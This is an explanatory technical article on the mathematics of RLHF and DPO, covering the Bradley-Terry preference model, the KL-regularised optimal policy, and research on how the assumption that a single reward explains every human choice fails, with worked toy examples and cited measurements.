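# How the assumptions behind alignment training objectives fail in practice

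## From human comparisons to a training loss

In alignment training, developers adjust a language model so that its answers match what people want. This follows a longer stage in which the model learns to predict text from a large body of writing. Few people could write down a formula for a good answer, so most methods learn from comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and the training procedure uses many thousands of these choices to adjust the model. The best-known procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces its origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), dates from 2023.

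Both procedures use a mathematical derivation to turn the comparisons into a training loss, a number that a computer reduces by changing the model. The algebra is correct, but the derivation makes assumptions about how people choose, what a neural network can represent and how much a dataset covers. Whether training produces the model that the derivation predicts depends on how well these assumptions hold in practice.

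### Policies, prompts and preference pairs

A user supplies a prompt, x, and the language model returns a response, y. The model assigns a probability to every possible response and draws one at random according to those probabilities. This makes the model a policy, written π(y|x), which gives the probability of response y given prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from the start of training, which developers have usually already fine-tuned on demonstrations of good answers. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the one a person preferred. The preferred response is y_w (for "winning") and the other is y_l.

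To illustrate the formulas, suppose the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" has only three possible responses. Response A is a brush-off, B is half an explanation and C is a good one. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

### One hidden score per response

To learn from comparisons, a training procedure needs some account of how people make them. The usual account is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a hidden score, its reward r(x,y), and a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

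P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)).

σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(x,y₁)) turns the first form into the second. When the scores are equal, each response has a probability of 1/2 of being chosen, and a wider gap makes the higher-scoring response more likely to be chosen.

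If the true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2, people prefer C to A with probability σ(2), about 0.881, and prefer C to B, or B to A, with probability σ(1), about 0.731. Roughly one judge in eight would pick the brush-off (A) over the good explanation (C). The Bradley-Terry model treats that disagreement as noise around a single shared score.

Nobody observes the rewards themselves, so developers fit a reward model r_φ, a network with parameters φ that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs one number. They choose φ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

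L_R(φ) = −E[log σ(r_φ(x,y_w) − r_φ(x,y_l))],

where E is the average over the preference pairs and log is the natural logarithm. Take a large sample of judgments between C and A, of which 88.1% favour C, and write d for the score gap that the reward model assigns. The average loss on these judgments is −[0.881 log σ(d) + 0.119 log σ(−d)]. It equals 0.693 at d = 0, falls to 0.365 at d = 2 and climbs back to 0.406 at d = 3. The minimum sits exactly at the true gap of 2, which is the logarithm of the odds that a person chooses C.

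*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models and used this loss with a small change in how pairs were grouped for training. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, so one ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. The researchers kept all the pairs from one prompt in a single training step, because a reward model trained on shuffled pairs overfitted after one pass through the data. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, and its dataset covered about 33,000 prompts.

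The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so the data cannot determine the rewards completely. Adding 5 to all three rewards in the toy case leaves every choice probability unchanged. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) relies on this when it replaces the rewards (2, 3, 1) with (1, 2, 0) to simplify an example. The added amount can vary between prompts but must be the same for all responses to one prompt, so r(x,y) and r(x,y) + f(x) give identical losses for any function f. The InstructGPT paper deals with this by shifting its reward model so that human-written demonstrations score zero on average.

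Only an additive constant in the rewards is left undetermined. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) mistakenly describes a Bradley-Terry reward as "scale-free". Doubling the toy rewards would raise the probability of choosing C over A from 0.881 to 0.982, and enough data would reveal the difference.

### Reward minus a penalty

With a reward in hand, the obvious next step is to train the policy to earn as much of it as possible. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out what this would produce. The policy with the highest expected reward puts all of its probability on the single best response, and it does so even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. A language model trained to that end would lose its variety. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

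J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The average runs over prompts x from the training set and responses y drawn from the policy π itself. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. For a given prompt it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient β, a positive number, sets the price of each unit of divergence. This is the KL-regularised objective. (Maximum-entropy objectives, a related family, have no reference policy and add a bonus for randomness.) The penalty has a second purpose too, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, spell out: a reward model is accurate only on responses like those in its training data, and the penalty keeps the policy near them.

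In the toy case with β = 1, the reference policy has an expected reward of 0.7 and no penalty, so J = 0.7. A policy that always returns C has a reward of 2 but a divergence of log(1/0.2), about 1.609, so J is only 0.391. At this value of β, always returning the best response is worse than not training at all, and the best policy must lie somewhere in between.

RLHF searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest average score. Text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so the training program cannot differentiate through the sampling of a response. Instead, it draws responses from the current policy π_θ, where θ is the network's parameters, and gives each one the score r_φ(x,y) − β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. A reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then uses these scores to estimate which change in θ would raise their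 average.

### The best policy in closed form

The objective also has an exact solution in theory, if the policy can be any probability distribution. Such a policy can be chosen separately for each prompt, so it is enough to solve the problem for one prompt. The steps below follow the appendix of Rafailov and colleagues and Lambert's slower explanation of it in *Lecture 6*.

The divergence is itself an average over responses from π, so it can go inside the same average as the reward:

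J(π) = E[r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation without moving the solution. The task becomes to minimise

E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β].

Because r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms merge into one:

E[log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)) )].

This is almost a KL divergence, but the denominator is not a probability distribution. Its values are the reference probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, and they don't sum to one. In the toy case they are 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, which sum to 2.793. If they did sum to one, the expression would measure the distance from π to that distribution, and the best π would equal it.

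The remedy is to divide by the sum. Define the partition function, or normaliser,

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β),

and with it the distribution

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Writing the expression in terms of π* leaves KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The policy π appears nowhere in Z(x), so only the divergence can change, and a divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality). The optimal policy is therefore π* itself. Multiplying back by −β gives a compact statement of the result:

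J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Korbak and colleagues published this solution for language models a year before DPO. They interpret it as Bayesian updating, in which the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence and π* is the posterior. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves the same identity in two lines and credits the result to a 2018 paper by Levine. The solution requires only mild conditions, which *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) lists. The reference policy and the candidate policies must give positive probability to the same responses, and Z(x) and the other quantities in the formula must be finite.

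For the toy case, dividing 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478 by 2.793 gives π* ≈ (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). The good explanation has gone from the least likely response to the most likely, and the brush-off still appears about one time in six. The objective's value at this optimum is log 2.793, or 1.027. The identity also gives the objective's value for every other policy. The reference policy falls short of the optimum by 1.027 − 0.7 = 0.327, which is its divergence from π*, and the policy that always returns C falls short by 0.637.

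The optimum depends heavily on β. Halving β to 0.5 raises the optimal probability of C to 0.801, while at β = 10 the optimum stays close to the reference, at (0.465, 0.308, 0.227).

Z(x) is easy to compute with three responses, but a real model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. With 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of exactly 100 tokens, and computing Z(x) exactly would require the reference probability and reward of every one. Sampling can give an estimate, but Rafailov and colleagues judged that even this takes too much computation to be of much use. The closed form describes the best policy but gives no practical way to sample from it.

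The proviso about "any probability distribution whatever" comes from the appendix by Rafailov and colleagues, which derives the optimum for a "general non-parametric policy class". Gopalan and colleagues call such a class tabular because it amounts to a table with a separate entry for each combination of prompt and response. An actual network has far fewer parameters than that table has entries. Korbak and colleagues had already noted in 2022 that a network may be unable to represent π*.

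### Turning the formula round

DPO avoids computing Z(x) by reading the closed form backwards. Taking the logarithm of both sides and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

So the optimal policy determines the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The part that varies between responses, β log(π/π_ref), is the implicit reward of a policy π. It is positive for responses that the policy makes more likely than the reference policy does, and negative for those it makes less likely.

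At the toy optimum, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. Each is the true reward minus log Z, which is 1.027. The difference between C and A is 0.973 + 1.027 = 2, the same as the difference between their true rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove that in any set of all reward functions that differ only by some f(x), exactly one has the form β log(π/π_ref), the one whose normaliser equals 1. Rewards of this form can therefore represent any Bradley-Terry preferences, as long as the reference policy gives every response some probability.

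Next, put the formula for the reward into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and vanishes when one is subtracted from the other:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( β log[π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] ).

For C against A this is again σ(2) = 0.881, but calculating it no longer requires Z. Z cancels because the comparison uses the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. A loss that scores a single response, or compares responses in some other way, generally keeps the normaliser Z, which must then be estimated.

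Up to this point every line has been an equality about π*, which nobody has. The last move puts the policy in training, π_θ, where π* stood, and fits it to the recorded choices by the same method as the reward model:

L_DPO(θ) = −E[log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )].

This is the DPO loss. It requires no reward model and no sampling during training, and the code for it in Lambert's lecture is four lines long.

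When training starts, π_θ usually equals π_ref. All implicit rewards are then zero, the predicted probability of every choice is 0.5, and the loss is 0.693 on each pair. The gradient of the loss is

∇L_DPO = −β E[ w · (∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)) ],

where the weight w is σ of the implicit reward of y_l minus that of y_w. A step against this gradient pushes towards a higher probability for the preferred response and a lower one for the other, and it pushes harder on pairs that the implicit reward currently orders wrongly. For a pair in which C beat A, the weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.119 once the gap has reached 2. With unlimited comparisons among the three toy responses and three freely adjustable probabilities, the loss is lowest when C leads A by 2 and B leads A by 1 in implicit reward. Only one distribution satisfies both conditions, and it is π*. In this idealised setting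 DPO finds exactly the policy that RLHF is looking for.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the substitution also requires the optimal policy to give the preferred response a higher probability than the other. The toy case suggests otherwise. With β = 10, the optimal policy still favours the brush-off, at 0.465 against 0.227 for C, so the condition fails. Yet the difference of implicit rewards, 10 × [log(0.227/0.2) − log(0.465/0.5)], is still 2, apart from rounding, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the correct 0.881. Their condition is relevant to whether π* is a policy worth having when the penalty is strong and the reference is poor. That is a fair question about the objective, but the derivation doesn't depend on the condition.

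### The data and the first tests

Rafailov and colleagues outline a procedure in which the reference policy generates pairs of responses and people then label them. They acknowledge that most users would rather use an existing public dataset. If the model that wrote the dataset's responses is unavailable, they recommend creating a reference policy by first training on only the preferred responses, so that it roughly matches the data. In both cases, the pairs stay fixed while the policy changes.

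The DPO paper's first experiment compared DPO with PPO on completing film reviews with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier supplied the preference labels and also served as the true reward, so the experiment could measure how much reward each method earned at a given divergence from the reference model. Over 22 training runs covering several methods, DPO earned the most reward at every level of divergence, beating even a version of PPO with direct access to the classifier. The test was about as favorable as one could design, because a single score decided every comparison. On summaries of Reddit posts, with training data from human preferences, GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. The largest models in these experiments had 6 billion parameters.

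Developers took a few months to adopt DPO. According to Lambert, people didn't work out suitable data and settings until autumn 2023, and the open models Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then prompted many others to work on DPO and its variants. He now describes DPO as one of several interchangeable optimisers that developers use over many rounds of feedback and training.

### Where each assumption enters

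Theorists break the assumptions down in slightly different ways. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) treats the Bradley-Terry model, realisability (some setting of the parameters yields the desired policy) and coverage (the data represent the responses that matter) as separate conditions. Yang and colleagues assume Bradley-Terry, approximate realisability, a finite sample of comparisons and a bound on how far the optimiser stops from the best fit. Raheja and Pochhi classify whole methods by preference model, form of regularisation and data source. Including those about the normaliser and the gradient, six assumptions connect the human comparisons to the trained model.

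| Assumption | Step at which it enters | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| One score explains choices | Writing the probability of a preference as σ of a difference of rewards | Each response has a single reward that accounts for everyone's choices, apart from logistic noise |
| The optimum can be represented | Minimising over all distributions to reach π* | Some setting of the network's parameters gives π*, or something close to it |
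| The trained policy can stand in for the optimum | Replacing π* with π_θ in the Bradley-Terry formula | Fitting the recorded choices moves π_θ towards π*, although the formula holds exactly only for π* |
| Fixed data suffice | Averaging the loss over a stored set of preference pairs | The stored responses represent those that the trained policy will produce |
| Z cancels or can be estimated | Subtracting the rewards of two responses to one prompt | The loss depends only on such differences, or a good estimate of Z(x) is available |
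| The computed gradient is that of the objective | Updating the parameters, from sampled responses in RLHF or from batches of pairs in DPO | The update follows, on average, the slope of the objective as written |

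## The assumption that one score explains every choice

Every step after the Bradley-Terry formula in the derivation, from the closed-form policy to the DPO loss, assumes that each response has a reward. But people can have definite preferences even when no such reward exists. The training loss still has a minimum in that case, so the developer gets a reward model with no warning that the assumption has failed.

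### What the Bradley-Terry model claims

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes how annotators would have to behave for the Bradley-Terry model to be exactly true. Each response has a fixed value. An annotator perceives that value plus a personal bias, and picks the response with the larger sum. The difference between the two biases is drawn anew for every comparison from the standard logistic distribution. Response y₁ wins when its advantage in value is larger than y₂'s advantage in bias, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of this.

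This account assumes that one number per response sums up its quality for everybody. It also assumes that the noise follows a particular distribution. With Gaussian noise, the formula becomes the older Thurstone model, and a gap of 2 gives the better response a probability of 0.977 instead of 0.881. Finally, it assumes that annotators differ only by chance, so someone who marks down a long answer in one comparison is no more likely than anyone else to do so in the next.

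The Bradley-Terry model also requires preferences to be transitive, in an unusually strict sense. Suppose people choose i over j, and j over k, at least half the time. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) lists three grades of transitivity. Weak transitivity requires that people choose i over k at least half the time, moderate transitivity at least as often as the lower of the two earlier rates, and strong transitivity at least as often as the higher. The Bradley-Terry model implies strong transitivity and also fixes the exact rate, because the log-odds of a choice, log[p/(1−p)], equal a difference of scores and so add up along a chain. In the earlier toy case, people choose B over A and C over B 73.1% of the time, a log-odds of 1 for each. They must then choose C over A with a log-odds of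 2, or 88.1% of the time. If they chose C over A 80% of the time, their choices would satisfy strong transitivity but still contradict the model.

### A test for the existence of a score

Because log-odds add up, there is a complete test. Write ℓ_ij for the log-odds that people choose i over j, so that ℓ_ji = −ℓ_ij. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that scores with ℓ_ij = r_i − r_j exist exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of compared responses. (The proof assumes that a chain of comparisons links all the responses and that no choice is unanimous.) If scores exist, the sum is zero because everything cancels:

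(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0.

Conversely, if the log-odds around every cycle sum to zero, some set of scores reproduces every log-odds. One response gets a score of zero, and every other response gets the sum of the log-odds along any path from it to that one. The choice of path doesn't matter, because if two paths had different sums, going out along one and back along the other would make a cycle with a nonzero sum.

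Suppose three equally large groups of annotators rank three new answers, A, B and C. One group ranks them ABC, another BCA and the last CAB. Each annotator is consistent, but two of the three groups prefer A to B (ABC and CAB), two prefer B to C (ABC and BCA), and two prefer C to A (BCA and CAB). Each majority is therefore 2/3, which gives log-odds of ln 2, and the sum around the cycle is 3 ln 2, about 2.08. Because this sum is not zero, no set of scores can produce these choices.

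If the annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the problem is symmetrical and the loss has a single minimum, so the best fit gives all three answers the same score. The reward model then predicts an even split on each pair, although people divide two to one. Its loss is 0.693 per comparison, while a model with the correct probabilities would reach 0.637. With equal rewards, the closed-form optimal policy is the reference policy, so even unlimited data on these answers would not change the language model.

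A nonzero cycle sum can occur even when every response has a score, if the logistic link is wrong. If choices followed the Thurstone model with scores of 0, 1 and 2, the log-odds would be 1.67 for each neighbouring pair and 3.76 for the outer pair, giving a cycle sum of −0.42. The three-group case is a more basic failure because the majorities themselves form a cycle, which no increasing function of score differences can produce.

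### What the fit converges to when no score exists

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what the Bradley-Terry loss minimises with unlimited data, whether or not scores exist. For a suitably normalised dataset it equals

constant + E[KL(p_ij ‖ σ(r_i − r_j))],

where p_ij is the actual share of people who choose i over j, KL compares the two yes-or-no distributions with these probabilities, and the average runs over the pairs in the dataset. The fit is therefore the Bradley-Terry model closest to the data, and a pair counts for more the more often it appears. When all choices are fairly even, as Xing shows, this amounts to a weighted least-squares fit of score differences to the log-odds. Whatever part of the log-odds runs in cycles drops out.

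The fitted scores can also put options in the wrong order. In Xing's example, careful reflection would give A a reward of 2, B a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0, but annotators do not examine every pair equally well. Xing models the log-odds of a choice as a default tendency plus the reward gap multiplied by an attention factor, which is large when the difference is easy to see. Suppose B's advantage over C is obvious while A's merits are subtle, and people choose A over B 59.9% of the time, A over C 59.9% and B over C 88.1%. The majority is right on every pair, but if the three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The reward model therefore ranks B first, because B's easy wins over C raise its score. The ranking also depends on how often each pair is compared. If annotators compared A with B more than about 1.43 times as often as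 each other pair, A would rank first without any change in anyone's opinions.

The worrying case for alignment is an answer with a serious flaw that few annotators notice. Annotators split almost evenly between it and a sound answer, which means a small difference in quality under the Bradley-Terry model. More labels of the same kind would not help. Xing proves that any rewards can account for any observed choice frequencies, given suitable default tendencies, so the frequencies alone cannot distinguish a close comparison from a poorly examined one.

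Developers can collect data in a way that guarantees that a single score explains the choices. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly if, for each prompt, the winning response comes from one distribution, p₊, and the losing response comes independently from another, p₋. The score is then log[p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)]. Developers meet this condition if they always pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's and label the strong model's as the winner. But the score then measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to produce an answer, which may differ from how much people value that answer.

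### Pooled annotators and hidden context

A single score fails in the three-group example because the dataset does not record who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context, meaning anything that influences a label but is not an input to the reward model. It may be the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed or a lapse of judgment.

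According to their main theorem, a reward model trained on pooled choices ranks responses by Borda count, a voting score that here equals a response's average probability of beating the others. This holds if annotators compare all pairs equally often and the reward model can represent any scores. In the three-group example, every answer wins half of its comparisons on average, so all the answers get equal scores. The theorem also explains Xing's reversal, because A wins 59.9% of its comparisons while B wins an average of 64.1%.

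A Borda count can differ sharply from the average benefit to users. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers the value of an answer by one unit for 80% of users and raises it by ten units for the other 20%. The mention adds 1.2 units on average, yet four comparisons in five go against it, because a comparison records which answer a person prefers but not how much they care. The paper proves that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average values from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. Ordinary reward modelling does recover that order if the variation caused by hidden context is independent and has the same distribution for every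 response, along with some mild technical requirements. Careless clicking could plausibly meet this condition, but differences in family income could not, because they affect answers that mention the grant more than answers that don't.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that anonymous forced choices are not enough for a developer to detect groups of annotators with different preferences. An even split could mean that everyone is guessing, that half the annotators firmly hold each view, or that nobody has a preference and the form did not allow them to say so. These cases call for different responses (averaging out the noise, personalising the model, or asking for more information), but they produce identical data. The paper proves that two changes to data collection would separate them. An option to abstain reveals how many people have no preference. Asking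 each person the same question twice reveals lasting disagreement, because where it exists, two random annotators disagree with each other more often than one annotator disagrees with their own earlier answer. The paper tests these results only on simulated data.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about annotators, no estimator of a broad standard type can consistently measure how much a reward gap varies between people. Raheja and Pochhi report that finding the underlying groups requires rankings of three or more responses. For example, suppose half the people in one population rank three answers ABC and half rank them CBA, while in another population all six possible rankings are equally common. People split evenly on every pair in both populations, and repeating a question would not help because each person would give the same answer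 again. Asking each person once to rank all three answers would tell the populations apart.

### Measurements on human annotators

Ordinary preference datasets rarely allow the cycle test. Sun and colleagues point out that each response usually appears in only one comparison, so the data contain no cycles. Some set of scores then fits any choice frequencies, and the assumption matters only when the network generalises across prompts. When labellers rank several responses, as they did for OpenAI's InstructGPT, no single ranking can contain a cycle.

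Xing therefore turned to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two chatbots, and gave each chatbot a score. The data contained 57,477 votes on 64 models. After Xing removed ties (31% of the votes) and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, the largest connected group had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. The scores left 4.2% of the weighted squared log-odds unexplained. In simulations where the Bradley-Terry model was true, sampling noise left an average of 2.5% unexplained, and rarely as much as 4.2% (p = 0.008).

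The excess is detectable but small. After a correction for noise, the best set of scores loses about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison, compared with one bit for a coin toss. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakens the result to p = 0.06. The data also pool votes from many voters on many prompts, which can cause a misfit even if every response has a proper score. So the test is evidence against a single score per chatbot, but only indirect evidence about a reward model, which takes the prompt as input.

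Evidence on the logistic link alone is even scarcer. The Arena test rejects the combination of scores and logistic link but doesn't show which of the two is wrong. The closest direct evidence comes from a visual task that Xing reanalysed, in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between tilted bars. Their pooled choices followed a logistic curve, but the slopes for individuals ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. The same real difference therefore produced very different log-odds for different people. It is not known whether text annotators vary as much.

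Disagreement between annotators is much better documented. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets that had previously released only combined ones. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five each. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases where all the preferences were slight. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

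The Bradley-Terry model predicts frequent disagreement between responses of similar quality, so disagreement alone does not contradict it. The reasons for the disagreement are better evidence against it. When Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs, they judged that length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Mistakes such as invented facts played a part in only 14% and 24%. An annotator's preference for short answers probably persists from one comparison to the next, whereas the model assumes that noise is independent across comparisons. Zhang and colleagues did not follow individual annotators over repeated questions, so they did not measure this persistence directly.

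The team also trained reward models on these labels and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. The models separated the two responses nearly as sharply in disputed pairs as in agreed ones. A model trained to predict combined HelpSteer2 ratings scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed, and 1.34 points apart when they strongly preferred opposite ones. Part of the problem is the common practice of replacing several labels with the majority's choice, which treats a three-to-one split as unanimous. On MultiPref pairs with high agreement, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.79, against 0.67 for one trained on every label. Even when trained on all the labels, the models did not clearly distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones.

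Siththaranjan and colleagues measured a practical harm of hidden context. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons in which annotators chose the more helpful answer with others in which they chose the more harmless one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on the whole, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the helpful half scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for the harmless half and 25.1% for the combined data. Discarding the helpful half is not a solution, because the model trained only on the harmless half was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers.

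### Measurements on AI judges

Some developers use a language model in place of human annotators. Cycles in its preferences are easy to count, but they are specific to that judge and its instructions. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found an intransitivity rate of 0.020 in labels that GPT-4o produced for the Nectar dataset. GPT-4o was more consistent than the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. But when the judges ranked answers in pairs, asking them to reason before deciding made their choices more accurate and less transitive, so a judge with fewer cycles is not necessarily more accurate.

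Language models also have preferences, which researchers elicit by making them choose between options. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 models and found fewer cycles in the more capable ones, with a correlation of −0.67. Some cycles came from a habit of favouring options in a certain position. Excluding the models with the strongest habit left 14 and weakened the correlation to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in a single model's choices as a mixture of several consistent orderings, like those of the three groups in the earlier example. Replacing a crowd of people with one model therefore does not ensure that a single score explains every choice.

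### Models without a single score

The most direct repair is to model each pair of responses instead of scoring each response alone. A general preference model gives each response a vector v(y) and sets the log-odds of choosing y over y′ to v(y)ᵀWv(y′). The matrix W is skew-symmetric (Wᵀ = −W), so swapping the responses reverses the sign (*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, 2026). This form can represent cycles. In the three-group case, if the vectors for A, B and C are at equal angles around a circle of suitable radius and W measures the signed area between two vectors, each log-odds is exactly ln 2 and the model predicts the correct 2/3 for each pair in the cycle.

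Without a single score, a response no longer has a reward r(x,y) to put into the closed-form policy or to cancel in DPO. The more flexible model also needs data that can constrain it. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, control this flexibility by limiting the complexity of the whole table of log-odds, and prove that their estimator's error shrinks at the best possible rate. In their best predictive model of professional StarCraft II matches, over 70% of the triples of players violated transitivity. That figure should not be carried over to judgments of text, because strategy games reward counter-strategies.

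Nash learning from human feedback gives training a new goal when there is no reward to maximise. It treats alignment as a game between two policies, each trying to produce the response that people prefer. Raheja and Pochhi define the solution as a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the three-group case, the solution returns A, B and C with equal probability, as in rock-paper-scissors. In Xing's example, it always returns A because a majority prefers A to each of the other two responses, so it avoids the Bradley-Terry reversal.

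The method does not measure how good a response is, and training must search for an equilibrium instead of optimizing towards a fixed target. It also does nothing for users with minority preferences. In the Pell Grant example, the equilibrium always leaves out the grant because 80% of users prefer that. The method also selects a flawed answer if most annotators miss the flaw.

Other researchers keep a score but make it uncertain. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning predicts a range of values for each response, either as a mean and variance or as probabilities over a set of levels. This can reveal hidden context. In the mean-and-variance version, the responses explained 89% of the variation in value on the helpful half of HH-RLHF and 77% on the harmless half, but only 53% on the combined data. A cautious developer can score each response by the low end of its range.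 Doing so in the version that uses levels cut the rate of preferring jailbroken answers from 32.1% to 13.4%, compared with 25.1% for the standard model. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, two points lower than the standard model's. The tests did not include training a chatbot on these reward models.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) develops a similar idea with a fixed scale of ratings, and shows that the Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every response's value follows a Gumbel distribution of the same shape. Its 32-billion-parameter model averaged 74.2 on four reward-model benchmarks, against 68.6 for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model. On one of the four, PPE-P, the Bradley-Terry model scored higher, at 68.3 against 63.9. The models also differ in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

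Both distributional methods draw the values of the two responses independently, even though the same person judges both. This discards information about which people prefer which response. The mean-and-variance version also cannot represent a majority cycle, because the response with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

Mixture models preserve that information by giving each group of annotators its own score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes versions of DPO that alternate between estimating which hidden type the preferences come from and training a policy for each type. In the three-group case, each group has a consistent ranking of its own. But the method can't identify the groups from anonymous pairs alone, and splitting the data leaves fewer labels for each group. It also produces several policies, so someone must decide which one each user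 gets or how to combine them.

None of these models can recover differences that annotators failed to notice. Detecting those differences requires better measurement, such as more time for each comparison. Response times may also help. In the visual task that Xing reanalysed, people averaged 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the largest differences, while their choices carried almost no information about the size of a difference.

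### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues defend ordinary reward models. They argue that a developer who wants to find good responses needs the reward model only to put responses in the right order, so a wrong link function does no harm if it stretches or squeezes the scores but keeps their order.

This is correct for best-of-N sampling, in which the developer draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It fails for the KL-regularised objective, where the size of the reward determines how far the policy moves. In the original toy case, the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1. Squaring the rewards to get 0, 1 and 4 preserves their order but raises the optimal probability of the best response from 0.529 to 0.892. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant would be equivalent to changing β, which developers tune anyway, but squaring changes the gaps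 between rewards by different factors.

The defence also assumes that the fitted order is right. Sun and colleagues prove this under conditions that include a true value for every response and annotators who become more reliable as the difference in value grows. Xing's example breaks the condition on annotators. The difference in value between A and C is twice that between B and C, yet people compare A and C correctly 59.9% of the time and B and C 88.1% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then wrongly ranks B above A, so best-of-N sampling would return B.

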